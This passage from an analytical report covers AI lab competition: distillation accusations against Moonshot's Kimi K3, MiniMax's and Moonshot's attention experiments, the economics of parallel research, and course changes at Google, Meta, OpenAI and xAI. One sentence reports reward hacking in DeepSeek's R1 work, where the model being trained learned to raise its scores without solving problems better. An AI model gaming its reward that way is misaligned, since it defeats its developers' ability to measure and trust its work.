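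Some evidence suggests that Moonshot AI's K3 was trained on Claude's outputs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. K3 could also have picked up the name from text on the web, and the finding doesn't show which version of Claude it might have learned from. thezvi believes that Fable probably contributed but that distillation is "nothing close to the whole story", since K3's size explains many of its gains. Lambert thinks Fable came too late to have had any influence. Both views are compatible with Moonshot's claim about its architecture, because a developer can both improve its architecture and distil.

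OpenAI was more cautious at first. In July, its president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot. The earliest activity it found was from the first week of July, too late to have contributed much to K3.

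By then, the American government had made the charge more broadly. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies in September. The agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, instead credits Chinese developers with finding much more efficient forms of attention.

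Each party benefits if its account is believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for the export controls it has long supported. The White House also has export controls to defend. Moonshot reportedly plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, so it has good reason to present K3 as its own achievement. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts without its records, or Moonshot's denial without Moonshot's training data.

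American companies have also distilled their rivals' models. According to Punto Informatico, Elon Musk testified that SpaceXAI had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and called the practice common in the industry. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. This was lawful because Moonshot had released K2.5 as an open-weight model.

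### Reported effects of the new defences

By November, better safeguards against distillation had reportedly contributed to Z.ai's missed release date and slowed Moonshot. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot had started to distil models from Google and Meta because it was getting less data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company's source estimated how much delay the safeguards had caused.

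If Moonshot can switch to other teacher models, a single company can do little to stop it from learning from model outputs by protecting its own models. Several American companies would have to restrict access at the same time, and open-weight models would still be available.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards will have an effect sooner than the new chip rules. He expects the safeguards to slow post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on compute will mainly affect the flagships' pre-training. Z.ai's experience doesn't fully match his prediction, since it released the smaller GLM-5.4 in November while its flagship was late.

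If a follower lost a fourfold gain from distillation and nothing replaced it, its lag would grow from four months back to ten and stay there as long as its effective compute grew as fast as the leader's. This supports Interconnected's view that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, except for a developer whose investors can't wait six months.

### Whether a developer that copies can lead

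A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it. Lambert points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well. A developer might also use one rival's model outputs to teach its own model programming and another's to teach it mathematics, and end up with a better all-round model than either rival's.

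But Anthropic could use Opus before its release, while a competitor has to wait until it can buy access. If the competitor then takes three months to collect the outputs and train on them, the frontier will have risen by about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The leader may also have a better model that it uses only internally. A developer that only copies will therefore stay at least a few months behind, unless the leaders stop improving.

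To overtake the leaders, a developer has to build a model that can do things the leaders' models can't. It could use reinforcement learning or invent a new method. Reinforcement learning improved R1-Zero's mathematics without a teacher model's examples, but it takes a lot of compute. Copying the leaders helps indirectly with both approaches because it frees compute for original research, although the leaders can still do much more of that research.

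## How developers discover a wrong direction and what testing another costs

Some of the methods a developer tries before anyone has proven them at full scale will fail. How much a failure costs depends largely on when the developer notices it.

### From small runs to full size

Developers usually start with runs that need very little compute and move to a larger one only after a good result. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot tested the more efficient form of attention that it later used in Kimi K3. The team began with two-layer models and artificial tasks, such as repeating a sequence of symbols in reverse order. It then compared variants of the design at a single model size and trained models of five sizes to see how the loss fell as compute grew. Finally, it trained several 48-billion-parameter models that differed only in their attention.

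The table shows roughly what one run at each step would cost, using the usual formula for training compute and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The last row assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, the same number DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

| Run | Parameters in use for each token | Tokens | Rent for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest of the five sizes | 653 million | 39 billion | $340 |
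| Largest of the five sizes | 1.7 billion | 128 billion | $2,900 |
| 48-billion-parameter comparison | 3 billion | 1.4 trillion | $56,000 |
| Released version of Kimi Linear | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | $230,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion | $46 million |

The real tests cost more, because Moonshot searched for the best settings at each of the five sizes, and each search takes many runs.

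The five sizes give five points on a scaling curve, which researchers can extend to larger models. Moonshot's new design needed less compute than full attention to reach the same loss, even though it used settings the team had tuned for full attention. But the largest of the five runs used only about nine times as much compute as the smallest, while K3 would have needed about 16,000 times as much as the largest. Even the 48-billion-parameter comparison used about 1/800 of K3's compute.

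The choice of test matters as much as the size of the model. Moonshot also compared its design with an older hybrid called GDN-H. *Kimi Linear* reports that GDN-H did better than full attention on short texts but worse on long ones, where it averaged 51.2 points to full attention's 52.2. A team that tested only short texts would have wrongly ranked GDN-H above full attention.

Testing parts separately can also mislead developers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several forms of attention that need less compute than full attention, using models with 340 million parameters. GatedDeltaNet was the most accurate on its own, but HGRN2 did best when each form was combined with some full attention.

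### Two kinds of error

Small tests can lead a developer to keep a method that fails at full size or drop one that would have worked. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas would work at full size, and that a small test correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. Eight good ideas pass the test, but so do 18 bad ones. A second test at a larger size, equally reliable and with independent errors, leaves about six good ideas and four bad ones. The two tests together eliminate almost four of the ten good ideas.

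Stricter tests therefore make a developer less likely to keep a bad method but more likely to drop a good one. Its own larger runs will eventually expose a bad method it kept, at a high cost, but it may never learn that it dropped a good one unless someone else makes that method work.

### What DeepSeek dropped on the way to R1

*DeepSeek-R1* is unusual in describing two approaches that failed. The first was a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle, these scores show the model being trained where its solution went wrong. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also ran into reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to get higher scores without solving the problem better. DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the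 scoring model, which takes additional compute.

The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind had used in its Go programs. The program explores many possible continuations and concentrates on those that a "value model" rates as promising. DeepSeek had its language model mark the steps of its reasoning, searched over these steps for good answers, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. It planned to repeat this process, with better models producing better searches. But a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, whereas a chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search, so it didn't get the repeated improvement it had planned.

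In the end DeepSeek relied on the simpler automatic checks it used for R1-Zero, without a second model to score the reasoning. DeepSeek places the two failures early in the project but, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out, doesn't say whether they came before or after R1-Zero. It is therefore unclear how much time they took.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was right to drop tree search permanently. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports better results in mathematics from tree search during training. Its model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the method could still fail at R1's size. DeepSeek limited its conclusion, noting that tree search can help a finished model find better answers if a good value model is available.

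Other developers can use such reports to skip experiments that have already failed. But a published failure can also lead them to drop a method that only needed a better implementation.

### Why MiniMax adopted linear attention and gave it up

Because full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a table of numbers, *S*, whose size never changes. In the simplest version, each new token adds its key *k* and value *v* to the table:

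*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

Doubling the length of the text then only doubles the computation, and the memory needed stays constant. But a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers build hybrids, in which some layers use full attention and the rest use the kind that needs less computation.

MiniMax used such a hybrid in MiniMax-Text-01 and then in its reasoning model M1. In October 2025 it released M2 with full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) says the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and that the company had confirmed this with small models. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts. For example, the model might have to find where a film's director was born when one document names the director and another gives the birthplace.

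MiniMax then developed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But MiniMax couldn't tell whether good results on this test would carry over to even larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test had revealed. M1 had also run into serious numerical precision problems during reinforcement learning, and MiniMax thinks it could have spotted them earlier.

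The software was another obstacle. Linear attention should theoretically need less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, many versions leave chips idle until data arrives, lose accuracy when numbers are stored at low precision, and are hard to combine with the techniques that make full attention efficient to serve. One of these is prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when several requests begin with the same text.

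MiniMax published no scores showing the hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from a different attempt to save compute, in which some layers could use only a "sliding window" of recent tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
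| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a language learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The pattern resembles the one MiniMax describes for linear attention. The familiar tests show no difference, and the harder ones show a large one.

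These tests were expensive compared with Moonshot's small runs. MiniMax trained variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. By the usual formula, training a model of M2's size costs about $130,000 per trillion tokens. All of M2's pre-training would cost about $3.8 million at the same prices.

Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If two equally good models each attempted every task once, their scores would differ by at least 4.5 points about one time in seven. To measure a difference half as large with the same confidence, a developer needs four times as many attempts. MiniMax finds it ironic that testing a method meant to save compute takes so much of it.

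The sliding-window test may also have understated how well the method can work. MiniMax started training the model with full attention and converted it to sliding windows partway through. Its researchers later concluded that important attention patterns form early in pre-training and hardly change afterwards. A model trained with sliding windows from the beginning might have done better, and MiniMax recommends studying OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, which use them.

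### How Moonshot made a hybrid work

MiniMax says at the start of its post that it is still working on efficient attention. Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, gives the same account in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Some readers still concluded from MiniMax's decision that efficient attention had failed altogether. The engineer tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this.

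On 30 October 2025, the day MiniMax's explanation appeared on the website Hugging Face, Moonshot submitted its paper on Kimi Linear, in which it claimed that a hybrid had beaten full attention in a fair comparison for the first time. Moonshot's version of linear attention lets different parts of the table fade at different learned rates. Before adding a token, it also corrects what the table already holds for similar keys. The hybrid alternates three of these layers with one layer of full attention.

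After training on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro and full attention scored 47.2%. On RULER, a set of tests with long texts, the hybrid scored 84.3 and full attention 81.3. The hybrid scored slightly lower on two of the long-text tests. Since MiniMax had seen the weakness only at larger scale, results from a model with 48 billion parameters couldn't show whether larger hybrids would have it.

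K3 was a much stronger test because of its size. According to SemiAnalysis, it keeps nearly the same mix of layers, with full attention in every fourth layer and the last one. Moonshot AI also had to solve some of the problems on MiniMax's list. Moonshot wrote its own software for prefix caching and reports that over 90% of the input in programming work now comes from the cache.

K3 came close to the frontier, so a hybrid can evidently support a very capable model. It's unclear whether the hybrid made K3 better, because nobody has trained a version of K3 with full attention throughout, and the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims comes from all of its changes together. K3 could also have some of the weakness MiniMax found and make up for it through size.

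Theory gives some reason to expect such a weakness. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that certain hybrid blocks with one full-attention layer can chain several look-ups only if their capacity grows at least in proportion to the square root of the problem's size. K3 has 24 full-attention layers, so the result doesn't show that it has this limit. The paper also proposes a remedy that lets the model retrieve stored data several times in a row.

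### When a rival succeeds with an abandoned method

Moonshot's success doesn't prove that MiniMax made a mistake, because the two companies used different kinds of linear attention and MiniMax needed a model in 2025, when its own version wasn't reliable. A direction is wrong for a developer that can't make it work before the money runs out or the result loses its value, even if another developer succeeds with it.

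After giving up the method, MiniMax kept pursuing the same goal. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, published in June 2026 by Lai, Xu and colleagues, including Sun, presents the design behind its M3 model. The model divides a text into blocks of 128 tokens, uses a quick scoring step to pick 16 blocks, and applies ordinary attention only to those. Ordinary attention therefore compares each token with at most 2,048 others, however long the text is.

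For a text of *N* tokens, the operations needed are

full attention: 2*HdN*²

sparse attention: *gsN*² + 4*HdN* × 2,048

where *H* is the number of attention heads (parallel comparisons in a layer) and *d* is the length of the lists of numbers they compare. The scoring step has fewer heads, *g*, and lists of length *s*. At a million tokens, the last term alone would be about 250 times smaller than the cost of full attention. But the scoring step still compares every token with every earlier one, so the total saving is 28-fold.

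MiniMax tested this design by training models with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and reports that it matched full attention. The test was larger than Moonshot's and avoided the conversion that had spoiled the sliding-window experiment. Both results come from the developers themselves.

About eight months after releasing M2, MiniMax returned to a form of attention that needs less compute. No one can know whether improving its linear attention would have got it there sooner or led to a weak M2 and lost customers.

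### The case for testing several directions at once

MiniMax and Moonshot together explored more than either could have alone. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), by the RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson, favours parallel projects within a single organisation when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI development often meets all three conditions, and a comparison like Moonshot's costs a tiny fraction of a frontier run.

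*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
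|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because with a second prototype the air force often avoids finishing a bad design. Building three is best if a month of delay costs $1 million.

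Scherer added the last row, objecting that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and building another only if the first is bad. This strategy is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months, so it is worthwhile if a month is worth more than about $540,000. Scherer also finds that testing in sequence becomes more attractive when each result helps choose the next test, and parallel testing when teams can learn from each other along the way.

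Organisations can combine the two. In one of Scherer's examples, each approach has a 5% chance of success and the organisation wants to be 95% sure of finding one that works. The cheapest plan over six periods tries 6 approaches in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods, stopping as soon as one works.

### What a small budget changes

Suppose that each research direction works with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, and takes six months to test. A developer that tests one at a time needs 3.3 tests on average (1/0.3), or 20 months. A developer that tests five at once finds at least one that works in 83% of rounds (1 − 0.7⁵), so it waits about seven months on average.

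| Strategy | Chance of success | Average wait if it succeeds | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, unlimited money | 100% | 20 months | 3.3 |
| Five at once, unlimited money | 100% | 7.2 months | 6.0 |
| One at a time, money for three | 66% | 10.6 months | 2.2 |
| Three at once, money for three | 66% | 6 months | 3 |

If each test has a 70% chance of failing, a developer with money for only three tests has a 34% chance that all of them fail (0.7³). Running the tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce that risk. To get it below 5%, the developer would need money for nine tests.

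Testing in sequence requires fewer tests than testing in parallel, but it takes the developer with unlimited money almost 13 months longer. At the recent rate of progress, the frontier would rise by about 15 points on Epoch AI's index in that time. A constrained developer may have to test in sequence because it lacks the chips and staff to run five projects at once.

This example assumes the directions fail for unrelated reasons, but they may share a flaw, such as bad data or a misleading test. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a flaw that makes every direction fail, and each direction otherwise has a 50% chance of working. Any single direction still has a 30% chance of working, but three directions now all fail 48% of the time instead of 34%, and five all fail 42% of the time instead of 17%. Testing more directions can't bring this risk below 40%, the chance of the shared flaw.

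In this case, three failures raise the probability of a shared flaw from 40% to 84%, so the developer should look for what the three directions have in common before testing a fourth. The risk of a shared flaw is a reason to choose directions that differ as much as possible, even if some look less promising.

A developer can gain more from a rival's success than from running another test. Suppose a rich competitor spends seven months testing five directions at once, and the one that works becomes known. A follower that waited could then train its own model with the new method in three months, for a total of about ten months, half the time it would need if it tested alone. Even a developer that has failed three times can recover this way if it has kept enough money for one more run. But a follower can't be first, and the method may stay secret or need more compute than the follower has.

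### The atomic bomb projects

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, is the best-known case of parallel research. According to Scherer, American authorities initially supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. They carried four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the early favourite would have been risky. In December 1941, experts considered gaseous diffusion and centrifuges the most promising ways to separate uranium. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, later produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942.

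Decades later, poorer countries came to prefer centrifuges. The Americans had dropped a method that worked, but it probably would not have worked in time for them. MiniMax may have been in a similar position with linear attention.

The project also pursued two bomb designs. The gun design fires one piece of material into another, while implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from reactors releases too many stray neutrons for a gun, so the reaction would start before the pieces had fully come together. The problem didn't affect the uranium gun. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos reorganised that summer, moved many of its people to implosion, and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. The change was quick partly because a group had already been working on implosion.

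Germany made the opposite kind of error. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite can do this if it is very pure. In 1941 a German measurement indicated that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because the sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from Norway. American physicists used purer graphite and had a reactor running in December 1942. Germany had still not built a working reactor when the war ended.

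Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. Some see it as a main reason for the German failure, because it tied the project to heavy water, which Allied attacks could cut off. Others argue that German officials knew purer graphite was possible and chose heavy water because of cost. In their view, Germany's decision in 1942 not to build an industrial programme was decisive, and a correct measurement would have led to a reactor sooner but not to a bomb.

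The second view seems more convincing, since the United States needed huge factories as well as a reactor. Either way, one faulty test could lead the German programme to drop graphite because no second team was pursuing it at full strength. The American approach required a budget that no constrained developer has, but a small developer can still repeat a cheap measurement before abandoning a direction.

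### What slows a switch

A developer may keep using a method after tests show it is failing, partly because of the money it has already spent. Suppose a company has spent $30 million on a project that needs another $10 million and has a 10% chance of success. An alternative would cost $20 million and has a 30% chance. Finishing the old project costs $100 million per expected success ($10 million/0.1), while the alternative costs about $67 million ($20 million/0.3). The company should switch if it can afford the $20 million, because the $30 million is gone in either case. Managers who have to explain the loss to investors may be reluctant to do so.

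Software and equipment, however, can lower the cost of the next attempt. Most tools for training and serving models are built around full attention, so a developer that uses something else has to write many of its own, as Moonshot did for prefix caching. Lai and colleagues designed MiniMax's sparse attention to reuse existing software. They report that a finished full-attention model can also be converted to it with almost no loss in quality, which saves a second pre-training run. Hardware can also make switching difficult, as DeepSeek found when it tried to move its training from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

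Specialised staff also make switching methods slower. Researchers who have spent years on one method know less about the alternatives, yet the company often relies on their judgement when a test gives an unclear result. A large company can give the new method to another team, but a small one may have to retrain its existing team, which will delay its next release.

Public commitments add to the pressure. After M2 came out, users asked MiniMax why it had "turned back the clock". The company gave a detailed account of what had gone wrong, and still returned to more efficient attention with a different method. A company that had raised money on the promise of a particular method would find such an admission harder.

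A developer can limit these influences by deciding before a test which result would end the project. This works best for large differences, such as the drop from 90 to 72 in MiniMax's long-text test. When the difference is smaller, like the 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, people who want to continue can still argue that the next run will look better, and they may be right.

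## AI companies that changed direction, and those that gave up

MiniMax changed one component of its models when it dropped linear attention, and DeepSeek went back to familiar hardware after its trouble with Huawei's chips. Other companies have had to make much bigger changes. Google, Meta and xAI reorganised their whole AI programmes, OpenAI and Moonshot moved effort from one kind of training to another, and at least five start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models.

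Recovery times in the table start from the date of the change. The amounts for Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot are estimates of the compute cost of their final training runs. For the five companies that gave up, the table shows the money they had raised, because they didn't publish the cost of all their models.

| Company | Direction taken | Sign that it was wrong | Change | Resources spent | Return near the frontier |
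|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Keeping its chatbot inside the company | ChatGPT's success | December 2022 | Unknown | 14 months to GPT-4's level, 20 to the top of a public ranking |
| Meta | Llama 4, including the very large Behemoth | Weak results; Behemoth never came out | June 2025 | About $115 million for Behemoth | 10 months to fourth place on a broad index, 16 to within two points of the leader |
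| OpenAI | Larger pre-training, up to GPT-4.5 | Small gains at a high price | September 2024 to February 2025 | Under $480 million | Never fell far behind |
| xAI | Very large models and a fast-growing company | Weak coding, loss of co-founders | March 2026 | Unknown; Tesla alone invested $2 billion | Not by July 2026 |
| Moonshot | More reasoning and reinforcement learning on models of about the same size | Growing gap to closed models | By July 2026 | About $7 million for Kimi K2's pre-training | Four to six months behind with Kimi K3 |
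| Inflection | Own models for a personal assistant | Too little revenue | March 2024 | About $1.5 billion raised | Left |
| Adept | Own models for operating software | Constant need for new funding | June 2024 | About $415 million raised | Left |
| Character.AI | Own models for chatting with invented characters | Other companies' models became good enough | August 2024 | About $190 million raised | Left |
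| Aleph Alpha | A European language model | Revenue didn't justify the investment | September 2024 | Over $500 million announced, much of it not equity | Left |
| 01.AI | Own large general models | Cost too high for a start-up | January to March 2025 | Reportedly several hundred million dollars raised | Left |

### Google's late start

Google had the technology behind ChatGPT before OpenAI released the chatbot. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and in May 2021 the company presented LaMDA, a model built for conversation. Google didn't open LaMDA to the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged its reputation. When ChatGPT attracted millions of users in late 2022, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Google then hurried out a chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error in its launch advertisement. In April 2023 Google merged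 Google Brain and DeepMind, two research groups that had been developing language models separately.

Google released Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4 came out. It roughly matched GPT-4 in Google's own tests. In August 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro gave Google its first lead on Arena's leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place there by a wide margin in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro led the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025.

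Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, thinks OpenAI let Google catch up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said in a podcast interview that OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly to keep its head start, while Google made many right decisions. He didn't name the mistakes, though he suggested that staff departures can be a symptom of deeper problems. He left OpenAI because he wanted to do riskier research than it allowed, so he isn't a neutral witness.

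Google could probably have caught up with OpenAI even if OpenAI had made no mistakes. At the end of 2025 the two used about the same amount of compute, and Google had its own chips, a profitable business and many of the field's best researchers. OpenAI's mistakes matter more for explaining how Google could get ahead. Google's own mistake was in timing and organisation, so it could correct course without first finding a new method.

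### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and announced a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. A version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Arena's leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

Scout also did badly in *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out their reasoning. Scout, with 109 billion parameters, managed tasks of about six seconds, in the range of models with one to three billion. Google's newer Gemma 4, with 31 billion, managed about a minute. The result is weak evidence about any single model, because *Think Fast* didn't adapt its prompts to each one. Kimi K2.6 scored only half as high as its predecessor, K2.5, although it does better on most other benchmarks.

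Meta never released Behemoth. In July 2025 the press reported that Meta had delayed it because of poor internal results and was discussing whether to drop it for a closed model. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the size of the company's data mixture, the training took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. Renting the chips for that at $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $115 million. The experiments behind it probably cost several times as much.

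Meta spent far more on recovering from the failed training run than on the run itself. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them packages worth over $100 million. Zuckerberg later set up a second AI unit under another manager, which many observers saw as a hedge against Wang's approach failing, according to Fortune (2026).

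Wang's group spent nine months rebuilding Meta's pre-training. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how Meta tested the new recipe by training a series of small models with it and fitting a scaling law to them. The new recipe reached a given level of performance with less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick's recipe needed. Meta attributes the reduction to changes in architecture, optimisation and data.

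If Meta's claim is right, Llama 4 suffered from a mistake in method as well as poor management. A tenfold gain in a year is about three times the field's progress if methods improve 3× a year, but only matches it if they improve 10× a year. Meta also says Muse Spark is more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", which can't include the unpublished base models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

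Outside tests confirmed much of the recovery. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Life After Llama*. It was weaker at long tasks that require tools. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis rated it 1,427 and GPT-5.4 1,676, The Decoder reports. These scores work like chess ratings, so Muse Spark would win about one in five direct comparisons with GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long tasks.

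Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to validate its recipe on each model before training a larger one. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the next model, which followed on 12 October. According to *Meta dévoile deux nouveaux modèles IA de pointe*, the strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58. In Meta's own tests, Muse Wonder Full beat both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on several coding and agent tasks.

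*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) attributed the claim that Meta had reached the frontier to the company, while *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) treated it as fact. The index supports the weaker claim that Meta was close behind the leader in October. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Meta changed direction with its next release, Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive work released on 9 November. Meta trained it with the help of Muse Wonder Full. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, with 36 points each. Meta can now use its own large model as a teacher, an advantage over companies without a frontier model.

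### OpenAI from larger pre-training to reasoning

OpenAI's change of direction overlapped with the project it replaced. The company had worked for more than a year on a much larger successor to GPT-4, which it released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then it had been offering reasoning models for five months. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of AIME mathematics competition problems, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o.

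Shortly before GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that it would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service in July. Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million in total, which is a rough upper limit on the cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

Larger pre-training still improved GPT-4.5, which was the best of the non-reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues compared. But it was a mistake to expect larger pre-training alone to deliver the next big advance, because training for reasoning improved models more, and for less money, in subjects such as mathematics.

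OpenAI could switch quickly because Tworek and others had been working on reasoning while the larger model was still in development. Los Alamos had been in a similar position in 1944, when a small group was already studying implosion. But Tworek said in the same interview that scaling up reinforcement learning has turned out less powerful than he first believed. He now thinks that systems with human-level general intelligence will also need to learn continuously from new experience.

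### xAI's rebuilding

On 12 March 2026, Elon Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The company wasn't short of money. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) reports that Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI six weeks earlier, and that SpaceX had then bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

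Musk didn't say which technical decisions had been wrong, but the visible problems were in staffing and priorities. Only two co-founders besides Musk remained, and he had admitted that xAI's Grok models were behind those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, xAI hired two senior people from the coding start-up Cursor and aimed to close the gap by the middle of the year. In mid-July xAI wasn't yet back among the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, where none of the four highest-placed models were its own. The index measures general ability, so it can't be used to determine whether xAI met its coding target.

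xAI's methods may also have been at fault. Epoch AI suspects that the company used compute inefficiently when it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, wrote *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* in March 2026, before Muse Spark came out. He described Meta's and xAI's troubles as two extremely expensive experiments that had refuted the idea that more compute and data are enough. Meta has since come close to the frontier by improving its training recipe and then using it to train larger models, which would be surprising if scaling had stopped working. The cases do support the more modest claim that a great deal of compute doesn't guarantee a good model.

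### Moonshot's return to larger pre-training

Moonshot moved in almost the opposite direction to OpenAI. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and renting the hardware to do this would cost roughly $7 million. Over the following year the company released several improved versions, but in April 2026 DeepSeek released a larger model, V4 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was more than two and a half times as large as K2 and used over three times as many parameters for each token.

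The Chinese analysis *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that K3 corrected an earlier strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning. It cites Moonshot's technical report, in which the team concluded that quick gains from letting models reason for longer had hidden a lack of progress in pre-training, and that this was an important reason the gap to the frontier had grown.

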